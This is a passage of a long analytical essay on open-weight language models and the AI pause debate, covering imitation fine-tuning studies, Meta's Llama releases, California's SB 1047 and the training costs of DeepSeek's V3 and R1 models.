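If B has 4,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,000 columns, together they contain 64,000 numbers, 250 times fewer than W. According to the memo, the reduction could be as large as several thousand times. Almost anyone with an idea could therefore produce an update for about $100, usually in less than a day, and share it as a small file.

These updates add up. One person can teach the model to follow instructions, and someone else can add a correction for dialogue or for using software tools. Each correction in the example can change the table in only eight independent directions, but the sum of many corrections can change it in many more. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch loses all such improvements to the old one. The memo's author concluded that many quick changes to small models would soon outweigh the head start of large ones, and claimed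 that the best small models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT".

The author then argued that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. Secrecy could not protect Google's lead, since researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, and suing every individual who ignored a licence was impractical. The author considered Google's control over how people used its models "a fiction", because anyone with a forbidden purpose could pick up a free model. The author recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models and try to lead the open community, as Meta had begun to do by accident.

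The memo ends with a timeline of the progress since February. The timeline puts Gerganov's program eight days too late and Vicuna eleven days too early.

The memo does not mention the pause, but it contains the best argument anyone had in 2023 that limiting large training runs would not slow AI down. If hobbyists could overtake the largest models through a series of $100 updates, inspectors at the largest data centres would miss the people making the advances. The same reasoning should also have made a pause easier for Google to accept. The author complained that giant models were slowing the company down, and if Google believed this, it would have lost little by agreeing not to train bigger ones.

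### What the copies had learned

LoRA lets people fine-tune a model with little computing power, but fine-tuning adds an ability only if the training data can teach it. The memo assumed that chatbots like Vicuna had acquired much of ChatGPT's ability by training on its answers. The main evidence for this was people's preferences among chatbots' answers.

One such chatbot was Koala, which a team at Berkeley trained in six hours for less than $100. In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) had about 100 paid raters compare its answers with ChatGPT's, and Koala matched or beat ChatGPT in more than half the cases. The memo reported this under a heading which claimed that real humans could not tell the two apart. But Geng and colleagues had left out coding questions because the raters could not reliably judge them, and they suspected that small models pick up the confident style of larger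 ones before they become equally accurate.

Most of the same team then tested this suspicion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which cited the memo as an example of the view they wanted to examine. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the two smaller LLaMA models on amounts of ChatGPT output ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of this output was a broad mixture of conversations that people had posted online. For comparison, they also made a narrow set of about 6,000 factual questions and answers of the kind found on Wikipedia.

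About 70 raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, which supported the memo author's view.

The researchers then gave the models tests with known answers, in general knowledge, factual questions and programming. On these tests the broad mixture of conversations brought no improvement over plain LLaMA, and sometimes made the model worse, even when they added more of it. The scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, show the pattern:

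| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

The copies came to sound almost exactly like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the copy both explained the difference between two machine learning methods with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but the copy's explanation was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

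A rater who doesn't know the subject will easily miss this. GPT-4's ratings didn't reflect it either, and followed the same trends as the human ratings when Gudibande and colleagues used the model as a judge. That casts doubt on the 92% that GPT-4 gave Vicuna and on Alpaca's near-tie, which was also based on judges' preferences.

Larger base models, in contrast, scored steadily better. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly changes how it presents that knowledge. A company that uses more data, more compute or better methods to build a stronger base model therefore does have a moat.

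This evidence is limited because the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and the researchers used only simple ways to collect and learn from ChatGPT's answers. They acknowledged that cleverer methods might work better. They also didn't test the memo's full scheme, in which many people accumulate improvements from many sources over years.

The narrow training closed about two-thirds of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT on factual questions. This raises a misuse concern, because someone who wants a model for a single task, such as writing convincing scam messages, doesn't need it to match ChatGPT at everything else.

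### Recalling old models and slowing new ones

Critics who said that AI had already spread too far may have meant that nobody can take back an existing capability. The evidence from spring 2023 very strongly supports this, but the letter's signatories had never proposed recalling anything.

They could also have meant that nobody can slow the arrival of new capabilities at the frontier. This doesn't follow from the spread of LLaMA. It would follow if people could start from published weights and surpass GPT-4 without a large training run, which is roughly the prediction in the memo. But the models offered as evidence had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT, which was itself weaker than GPT-4. Nobody had shown whether a limit on large runs would slow the frontier, and Gudibande and colleagues did not study systems of that size.

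Kapoor and Narayanan argued that progress now came from connecting models to other software. The imitation study did not examine such connections, so its results do not contradict their view. If they were right, a pause would not have affected an important kind of progress. They gave little evidence, however, that software built around a weak model could replace a stronger one.

A policy can make this distinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later proposed a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability while people kept access to current AI applications.

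### One expensive training run

Supporters of a pause could fairly reply to the excitement over cheap chatbots that Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala all started from weights Meta had paid to train. LMSYS put the original training of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA at 135,000 chip-hours. Training Vicuna from those weights took eight chips one day, or 192 chip-hours, about a seven-hundredth as much. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that Alpaca depended "directly and critically" on the work of others, and thanked Meta first. The $300 spent on training Vicuna paid for only the last step, and a government could still control the expensive steps before it.

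Koala's 48 chip-hours cost just under $100 at discount rates, or about $2 each. At that price, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA would have cost some $270,000 in chip time. The 65-billion-parameter model needed about seven times as much compute and would have cost roughly $2 million. Salaries and failed experiments would add to both figures. GPT-4 used an estimated 37 times the compute of the largest LLaMA, so by the same rough arithmetic it would have cost more than $70 million. These sums support the reply at the frontier, where only a few organisations could pay. They support it much less for models of LLaMA's size, which a start-up or a well-funded university could afford.

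Other organisations did train such models. On 28 March, the chip company Cerebras released a family of models it had trained from scratch, which the memo's author took to mean that the open community no longer depended on LLaMA. OpenLLaMA was first released a month later, under a licence that allows commercial use, according to Sapling's *Koala vs. OpenLLaMA*. Willison (2023) reported that the software company Databricks had trained GPT-J, an existing model from 2021, on Alpaca's training data, and that the result felt much more like ChatGPT. All of these models used far less compute than GPT-4, so the pause would have permitted them.

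The reply also does not cover the case where a company publishes a much stronger base model. Gudibande and colleagues found that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the behaviour of the other's chatbot. If someone had leaked or published a model as strong as GPT-4, others could probably have turned it into a capable assistant within days, for very little money. The letter left the company that trained such a model to decide whether to publish it, and in 2023 no law required the company to ask anyone first.

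## How Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 made open release a company policy

On 18 July 2023, Meta published Llama 2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta had offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, but almost anyone who accepted the licence could download Llama 2, and most businesses could build products on it. Meta was now publishing its models as a matter of policy, a month after two US senators had asked whether it had a policy of withholding models above a certain capability.

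### From a leak to a decision

Meta released Llama 2 itself and planned to publish its successors, so critics could ask the company to stop, and a legislature could make it meet conditions before publishing. Nobody could have petitioned the person who leaked LLaMA, because Meta could not identify them. Petitions and laws would not affect the copies that people had already downloaded, so the argument moved to the models Meta had yet to release.

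Meta called Llama 2 open source, but *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) pointed out that the licence shut out competitors. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's separate permission, and nobody could use Llama 2's answers to improve a rival language model. A news report reposted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI* was therefore wrong to say that Meta had released the weights "without any restrictions". Meta also did not release the training data. According to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community*, Meta later argued that openness should be a spectrum because large models are so costly and complex.

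The pause letter of March 2023 would have allowed Llama 2, because it asked labs to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 4% of the estimated training compute for GPT-4.

### The protest at Meta's San Francisco office

Holly Elmore, an activist who also campaigned for a pause, organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office for 29 September 2023. Her announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023), called on Meta to stop the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights, take the risks of AI seriously, and take responsibility for harms its models caused. She argued that a published model cannot be safe if anyone can remove its safety measures. According to the press notice, insideHPC's *Protestors to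 Meta AI* (2023), Meta was the target because, unlike other leading laboratories, it said it would keep releasing weights. One banner read "Don't open source doomsday", according to DailyAI.

Elmore timed the protest for 4 p.m. so protesters could talk to employees leaving work. She had planned to accuse Meta of misusing the term "open source", but dropped the point after a commenter on *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* objected that it would sound like a demand for Meta to publish more.

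The same commenter disputed the statement that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe", arguing that the Llama models released so far would do more good than harm. The commenter thought the protest should target the policy of publishing weights, because of what future models might do. Elmore replied that people could already use the models for harm and that later releases would be worse. The commenter had the stronger argument, since nobody had documented serious harm from Llama 2, and activists who raise the alarm about a weak model will find it harder to persuade people about a strong one. But the objection doesn't weaken the main demand, because if Meta meant to publish every generation, it would be too late to withdraw a model once it proved dangerous.

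Another commenter planned to attend despite being "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now". The two positions were consistent because the protesters were not asking for a pause. Meta could have met their main demand by keeping its next model private, while still training it as fast as it liked. One sceptic thought Meta was the wrong target because three other companies were ahead of it and racing harder towards human-level AI.

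### Belrose's case against a pause

On 16 September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, began a debate on pausing AI. Most participants took seriously the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Those who favoured slowing down wanted a pause timed for just before AI became dangerous, an indefinite halt, or a regulator. For example, David Manheim proposed a monitoring agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

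The most discussed essay was *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, by Nora Belrose (2023), the head of interpretability at EleutherAI, a laboratory that publishes its own models. She argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely, because researchers learn how to make AI behave as people intend by testing their methods on real systems, and a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought earlier work on AI safety had gone badly because researchers had nothing realistic to study.

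Belrose's second argument concerned hardware. Chip performance per dollar had been doubling every two and a half years, and most proposals for a pause did not cover chip development. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, laboratories would use that power immediately, and capabilities would jump. She expected almost all the danger of losing control of AI to come from such jumps, because they leave no time to notice and correct a fault.

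She also thought a worldwide pause was very unlikely, because each country would gain so much by refusing to join. A pause in only some countries would drive careless researchers to the others. Laboratories would also look for loopholes, such as training a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 but using them more efficiently.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* does not discuss open models, but a commenter asked Belrose whether she would at least support laboratories keeping their weights private. She replied that publishing weights might make a sudden takeover by one system less likely, because it spreads capabilities more widely, and that outside scrutiny can improve security. She accepted that misuse was a real concern but thought people exaggerated it, and she favoured publishing weights "with reservations".

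This fits her fear of a single system pulling far ahead. It fits less well with her warning about careless laboratories in countries outside a pause, because those laboratories could build on anything published elsewhere. She didn't say how she would weigh these two concerns against each other.

Open models also complicate Belrose's argument about research. She called neural networks "white boxes" because researchers can read and change everything inside them, but only people who hold the weights can do this. In September 2023, nearly everyone lacked the access needed to study GPT-4's internals, with or without a pause. A cap on training that still let laboratories publish existing models could have given outside researchers much better material than they had. Commenters added that GPT-4 alone could occupy researchers for years, and that attempts to explain how models work internally had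 barely got beyond GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019.

Elmore, another participant in the debate, thought the disagreement began much earlier, with Belrose's opening claim that the burden of proof falls on those who want a moratorium. Belrose's reason was that societies don't pause most new technologies. Another commenter replied that people don't usually create life forms more intelligent than themselves either. Neither comparison settles who bears the burden of proof, and evidence about the spread of Llama wouldn't either.

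### What a lasting pause would need

In *The possibility of an indefinite pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) asked what it would take to keep a pause in force for decades. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He pointed out that temporary measures can become permanent. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant.

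Barnett based his argument about enforcement on the falling cost of training. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. Researchers had also estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. If both trends applied to language models, a training run that cost $100 million would cost less than $1 million four years later. Barnett thought someone might eventually train a human-level AI with only 10²⁴ FLOP, a little more than Meta had used to train Llama 2. That much compute cost on the order of $1 million in 2023.

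Barnett calculated that even if an international ban raised the cost of chips by 1,000%, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade. Better algorithms would be even harder to stop, because researchers find them in small experiments and share them in papers. To stop them, police would have to suppress what most people regard as free speech. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a "global police state", although he called this conclusion uncertain.

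Published weights are a small part of this argument. Barnett mentioned that a finished system would be cheap to copy and might run on consumer devices, but training costs would fall even if every laboratory kept its weights secret. Publication matters because it lets a small group download a model in hours instead of waiting years until it can afford to train one. Someone who expects a pause to last five years therefore has more reason to worry about releases than someone who expects it to last thirty and then fail because anybody can train the forbidden system.

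Several people who replied to Belrose thought enforcement could work for long enough to be useful. One compared it with the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments accepted even during the Cold War. If a country expels the inspectors, others assume it is building a bomb and respond with sanctions or threats. Another noted that only a handful of companies make advanced chips or run large data centres, so regulators could require them to detect and remotely shut down large training runs. A sceptic answered that governments would never audit their own secret laboratories.

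People also disagreed about how high the cap should be. One commenter agreed with Belrose that a low cap would be easy to evade and would let other countries overtake, but thought a high one could avoid these problems, for example a limit of about 10²⁶ FLOP that doubled every year. Another, like Yudkowsky, wanted regulators to lower the limit regularly as algorithms improved. Based on Barnett's nine-month figure, a limit that doubled each year would allow effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, to grow about fivefold a year, while a limit that held capability constant would have to fall by 60% a year.

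A developer could also get around any limit on single runs by training a hundred specialised models, each just below the limit, and connecting them into one system. One reply proposed limiting each developer to a single run near the threshold per year, with financial audits to expose shell companies. That might restrain a developer working alone, but it would do less if several laboratories each published a permitted model, because anyone could then download and combine them. Nobody in the thread had evidence that such a combination would match one larger model.

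### The Mozilla statement on safety and openness

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit began. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who had argued against the pause letter in April, both signed it. The signatories acknowledged that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

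*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay published by the teaching and research group fast.ai, had made a similar argument earlier in 2023. It warned that safety rules could create the kind of power imbalances that had historically led to violence. It proposed regulating high-risk applications instead, and argued that more people with more kinds of expertise would be better at spotting threats, as in computer security.

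The comparison with computer security is only partly convincing. When an outsider finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers can publish a fix for users to install. If the flaw is that a downloadable model will help with an attack, the developer can fix the next version, but an attacker has no reason to install it. Scrutiny still helps people defend against misuse of the model and helps developers improve later ones.

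The Mozilla statement does not mention a pause, and its main argument is much stronger against a ban on releasing weights than against a limit on training. A ban on release would leave the best systems with the few companies that built them. A training limit at GPT-4's level would have stopped those companies from pulling further ahead while everyone else kept training and publishing models up to that level, so the gap between open and closed models would probably have narrowed. A supporter of the statement could still worry that the agency enforcing the limit would become too powerful, or that the leading companies would help write its rules.

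### Llama 3.1 and a threshold from 2023

On 23 July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. It is a dense model, so the rule of thumb for training compute applies directly. Meta reported using 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's technical report gives the same total, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier. Anyone could now download a model trained with more compute than the letter's threshold.

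The table compares three Llama models with GPT-4. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Developers reported the scores themselves, so the testing conditions may differ slightly.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 86.4 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 82.0 |
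| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 87.3 |

The letter's limit marked the frontier in March 2023 but no longer did by July 2024. If governments had adopted it that summer, they could have stopped new training runs above the limit, but people would still have had a model that exceeded it, so the limit would have come too late for any purpose that depended on nobody having such a model.

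A pause begun in 2023 would not necessarily have been futile, however. Meta could train Llama 3.1 because no pause was in force. If governments had imposed and enforced a lasting moratorium at GPT-4's level, the training run would have been illegal. It would also have been hard to hide, because Meta used up to 16,000 H100 chips, which would have needed about eight weeks even at half their peak speed. Hobbyists still could not train such a model. Meta was one of the richest companies in the world and belonged to the small group of developers the letter was aimed at.

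A six-month pause, the minimum the letter called for, would have made little difference to Llama 3.1. It would have ended around October 2023, and Meta was still training the 405-billion-parameter model in April 2024. The delay might have carried over into later projects, but the release date doesn't show whether it would have.

Meta could have trained and published the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 under a moratorium set at GPT-4's level, because the model used less than a third of GPT-4's estimated compute. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had scored 70% on MMLU, and Llama 3 closed almost three-quarters of the gap between that score and GPT-4's. This roughly matches Barnett's estimate of algorithmic progress, which implies that the compute needed for a given performance would fall by almost two-thirds in 13 months. One exam is a narrow measure, and developers sometimes train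 on material that resembles the questions. Still, even if everyone had obeyed a fixed limit on compute, an open model could have come close to GPT-4, at least on this exam, in little more than a year.

### Zuckerberg's argument for open release

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" the day the company released Llama 3.1. He compared closed models with the proprietary versions of the Unix operating system that companies once sold. Linux, a free alternative, eventually overtook them because many people improved it and built tools around it. He expected AI to develop in the same way.

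Much of Zuckerberg's case was commercial. Developers could fine-tune Llama for their own needs, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid dependence on a supplier that might raise prices or change its terms. Meta had long resented the limits Apple placed on its apps, and he did not want a competitor to have similar control over access to AI. Publishing Llama cost Meta little revenue because selling access to models was not its main business. Meta also needed others to adopt the model. *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (Bender, 2026) quotes him as writing that Meta would "fare no better than the closed variants of Unix" if it were the only user.

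A weakness of the Linux comparison is that Llama's users could not contribute to the training run that produced its weights, whereas thousands of programmers can each contribute a piece of an operating system. Users could improve tools and share fine-tuned versions, but the next generation depended on Meta's willingness to pay for it. This made open release easier to reverse for Llama than it would be for Linux, and in April 2026 Meta launched a closed model, Muse Spark.

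On safety, Zuckerberg distinguished accidental harm from deliberate misuse. He thought open models would cause fewer accidents because more people could examine them. On misuse, he argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large companies could use them to defend themselves against criminals because they would have more chips to run them on. This is plausible for spam or network intrusions, where defenders can run more copies of the same software, but less so for a biological weapon, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and extra chips do not protect people from infection.

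This argument also does not depend on further progress at the frontier. If training stopped at the level of Llama 3.1, defenders would keep their advantage in chips, because a halt to larger training runs would not limit how many copies of a model they could run. The argument would fail if criminals or hostile states could ignore the pause while defenders obeyed it.

Zuckerberg rejected the idea that American companies could keep AI from China by closing their models. He argued that a model fits on a thumb drive and that most technology companies could not stop a capable state from stealing one. If he was right, a ban on publishing weights would protect much less than its supporters hoped, at least against states. But his argument is no reason to expect a halt to training to fail, because spies can't steal a model that no one has trained.

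Fortune (2024) reported that in November 2024 Meta put more emphasis on the national interest, presenting Llama as a contribution to the security and prosperity of the United States and its allies. A month later Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, said at a conference that AI would progress in the coming decades only "if we go the open route" (Fortune, 2024). His claim was hard to reconcile with the fact that the first models at each new level of capability had mostly been closed.

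### Washington monitors and California vetoes

A group of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society took a more moderate position in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that open and closed models would inevitably coexist. They knew of no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should have withheld. They called this judgement tentative because methods for assessing a release's effects were still primitive, and they accepted that the harm from an open model could be irrevocable. For some future models they recommended "precautionary friction", such as giving a few outsiders access before wider release.

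Carnegie, the think tank that convened the group, published the paper on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. The group had held its discussions in April, so the finding does not cover the 405-billion-parameter model.

The US government came to a similar conclusion a week later. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden had asked the telecommunications agency NTIA to study open-weight models. On 30 July 2024, the agency reported that the evidence did not justify restricting them at that time, but did not rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act.

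The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, the danger they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so a regulator might approve every one while the total danger grew. Monitoring gives useful warning only if officials learn of a dangerous ability before somebody publishes a model that has it. They would therefore need to study closed models, which usually reach new abilities first, and assume that open ones would follow.

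The agency's advice concerned only publication, so a government could have followed it and still limited large training runs.

California's legislature went further at the end of August 2024, when it passed Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before training began.

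Open-source developers had feared that the shutdown duty would outlaw publication, since no company can switch off copies held by others. Wiener amended the bill, and the final text limited the duty to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A company that published a covered model could comply by turning off every copy on its own servers, even if thousands of other copies kept running. Extending the duty to those copies would have effectively banned open release above the threshold.

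The duty of reasonable care was a greater obstacle to publication because it extended to modified copies. A developer remained responsible for them unless someone else fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would just exceed the bill's main threshold, and a user would have to fine-tune it on 5 trillion more tokens to take over responsibility. Almost nobody would do that, so the original developer would have had to consider in advance what strangers might do with its weights. Llama 3.1 was exempt because its training used less than 40% of the compute that would have brought it under the bill.

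Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Llama 3 partly supports his objection, since it approached GPT-4 on a general exam with far less compute. But that is a reason to add a test of what a model can do, and it hardly justifies leaving the largest models without the bill's duties.

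Newsom also wanted the law to consider whether a company used AI in a high-risk setting. Like other restrictions on use, this could work well when a hospital builds on Llama, but not when an anonymous person downloads the same weights to plan an attack.

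## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and the argument from cheap training

In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American systems. DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost less than $6 million. Until then, the most disputed open-weight releases had come from Meta, which is subject to American law. Because DeepSeek was not, opponents of a pause could now argue that a Chinese competitor would keep going and would need very little money to do so.

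### How DeepSeek trained the two models

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. For each token, a trained router picks 8 of 256 "experts", according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on building variants of DeepSeek's models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, the rule of thumb for training compute gives:

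6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of the compute estimated for GPT-4 and less than a tenth of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 88.5% on the MMLU exam, slightly above both models. If a worldwide pause on training above GPT-4's level of compute had still been in force in December 2024, it would have allowed DeepSeek to train V3.

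R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI had released a preview of its own reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek began with V3's base weights and first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero, using a method that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic, and a program checked them against the known result or ran them through tests. Training then made the better answers more likely, according to a score for each one:

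A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here r is the reward for the answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to write a worked solution, so the method is cheap to run on many questions.

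R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, adding readable examples and a reward for sticking to one language. In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 was slightly ahead of o1 on one programming test (65.9% to 63.4%), slightly behind on MMLU (90.8% to 91.8%), and far behind on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China.

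DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. V3 first came out under the company's own licence, which allowed commercial use but forbade certain applications, including military ones. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, two of them built on Meta's Llama, which it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared for R1.

### The reaction in markets and in Washington

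R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and DeepSeek's app soon topped the download chart in Apple's App Store. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American history, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI 'Shadow of Evil'* (2025). Investors apparently feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer of them.

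President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" (Goldstein and Salib, 2025, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*). On 31 January OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, which the Center for AI Safety described as a response to R1. According to Semafor, Josh Hawley, one of the two senators who had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak, called for a law that would threaten Americans with prison for using Chinese open-source models. Such a law might keep American companies from using the models, but it would not slow DeepSeek's next training run.

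### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export rules. DeepSeek did not report what it had actually paid. It multiplied the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and later did the same for R1:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
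|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The first three rows add up to the famous figure of $5.576 million, which is plausible. If DeepSeek performed 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, or 35% of the H100's peak speed. Outsiders can't confirm how many tokens DeepSeek used, but the reported figures are consistent with each other.

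*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its cost figure excludes earlier research and the smaller experiments with architectures, algorithms and data that preceded the final run. DeepSeek also used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 some of its reasoning, and 5,000 chip-hours cannot have covered that model's training. The R1 total omits preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips. Neither total includes salaries.

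The largest omission from the $5.6 million figure may be the rest of DeepSeek's hardware. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the competitor Anthropic, cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. He acknowledged that nobody had confirmed the number. If it is right, V3's final run used about 4% of DeepSeek's chips, and the whole stock was worth about 180 times the headline cost. A newcomer with $5.6 million could have rented the chips for that run but would still have needed to know which run to attempt, which DeepSeek had learned from years of work on a larger budget.

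The $5.6 million covers only the last step of one project, but commentators often compare it with the billions that American companies spend in total. Amodei put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model closest to V3, at "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about four to nine times as much as V3. He also thought Sonnet was clearly better at some tasks, such as practical programming.

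### Why cheaper models don't make the frontier cheap

Amodei explained the difference with made-up numbers. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train can solve 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million can solve 40%, and one that costs $100 million can solve 60%. Then someone finds a way to get twice as much out of each chip. Training a model that solves 40% now costs $5 million, and training one that solves 60% costs $50 million.

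A company could keep the savings when training gets cheaper, but Amodei argued that companies almost never do, because a smarter model is worth so much. In his example, the cost of matching last year's model has halved, so the same budget buys twice as much. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so a doubling adds about six, and a company that keeps spending $100 million gets a model that solves about 66% of the tasks. The best model therefore costs as much as before, or more if the company decides that better returns justify a bigger budget.

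He guessed that the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model released in December 2024 should have been three or four times cheaper than American models from earlier that year. He judged V3 to be weaker than those models by about a factor of two in effective compute, so a cost eight times lower would have been "on trend".

This conclusion relies heavily on his guess. A 2020 paper from his team had put the gain from better algorithms at only 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, the expected saving would have been a little over threefold, and DeepSeek would have been ahead of the trend. Amodei replied that the old estimate left out hardware and efficiency, and that progress had probably sped up since. Other figures support his guess. By the rough arithmetic used earlier for LLaMA, the chip time for GPT-4 cost more than $70 million. V3 scored slightly higher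 on MMLU 21 months later for less than a twelfth as much, so the cost of reaching that score fell about fourfold a year. Matthew Barnett's 2023 estimates, which he had used to argue that a lasting pause would be hard to enforce, implied a fall of a little more than threefold a year.

R1, by contrast, was cheap because reinforcement learning of this kind was new, and companies were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could make a good reasoning model, provided they already had a strong base model. He expected that to end quickly as companies raised their spending on this stage of training to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

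Any fixed limit on compute becomes weaker when a given ability gets cheaper to train, as LLaMA and Llama 3 had already shown. But training the best model in the world in January 2025 still took a great deal of money. Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars.

### Amodei's case for chip controls

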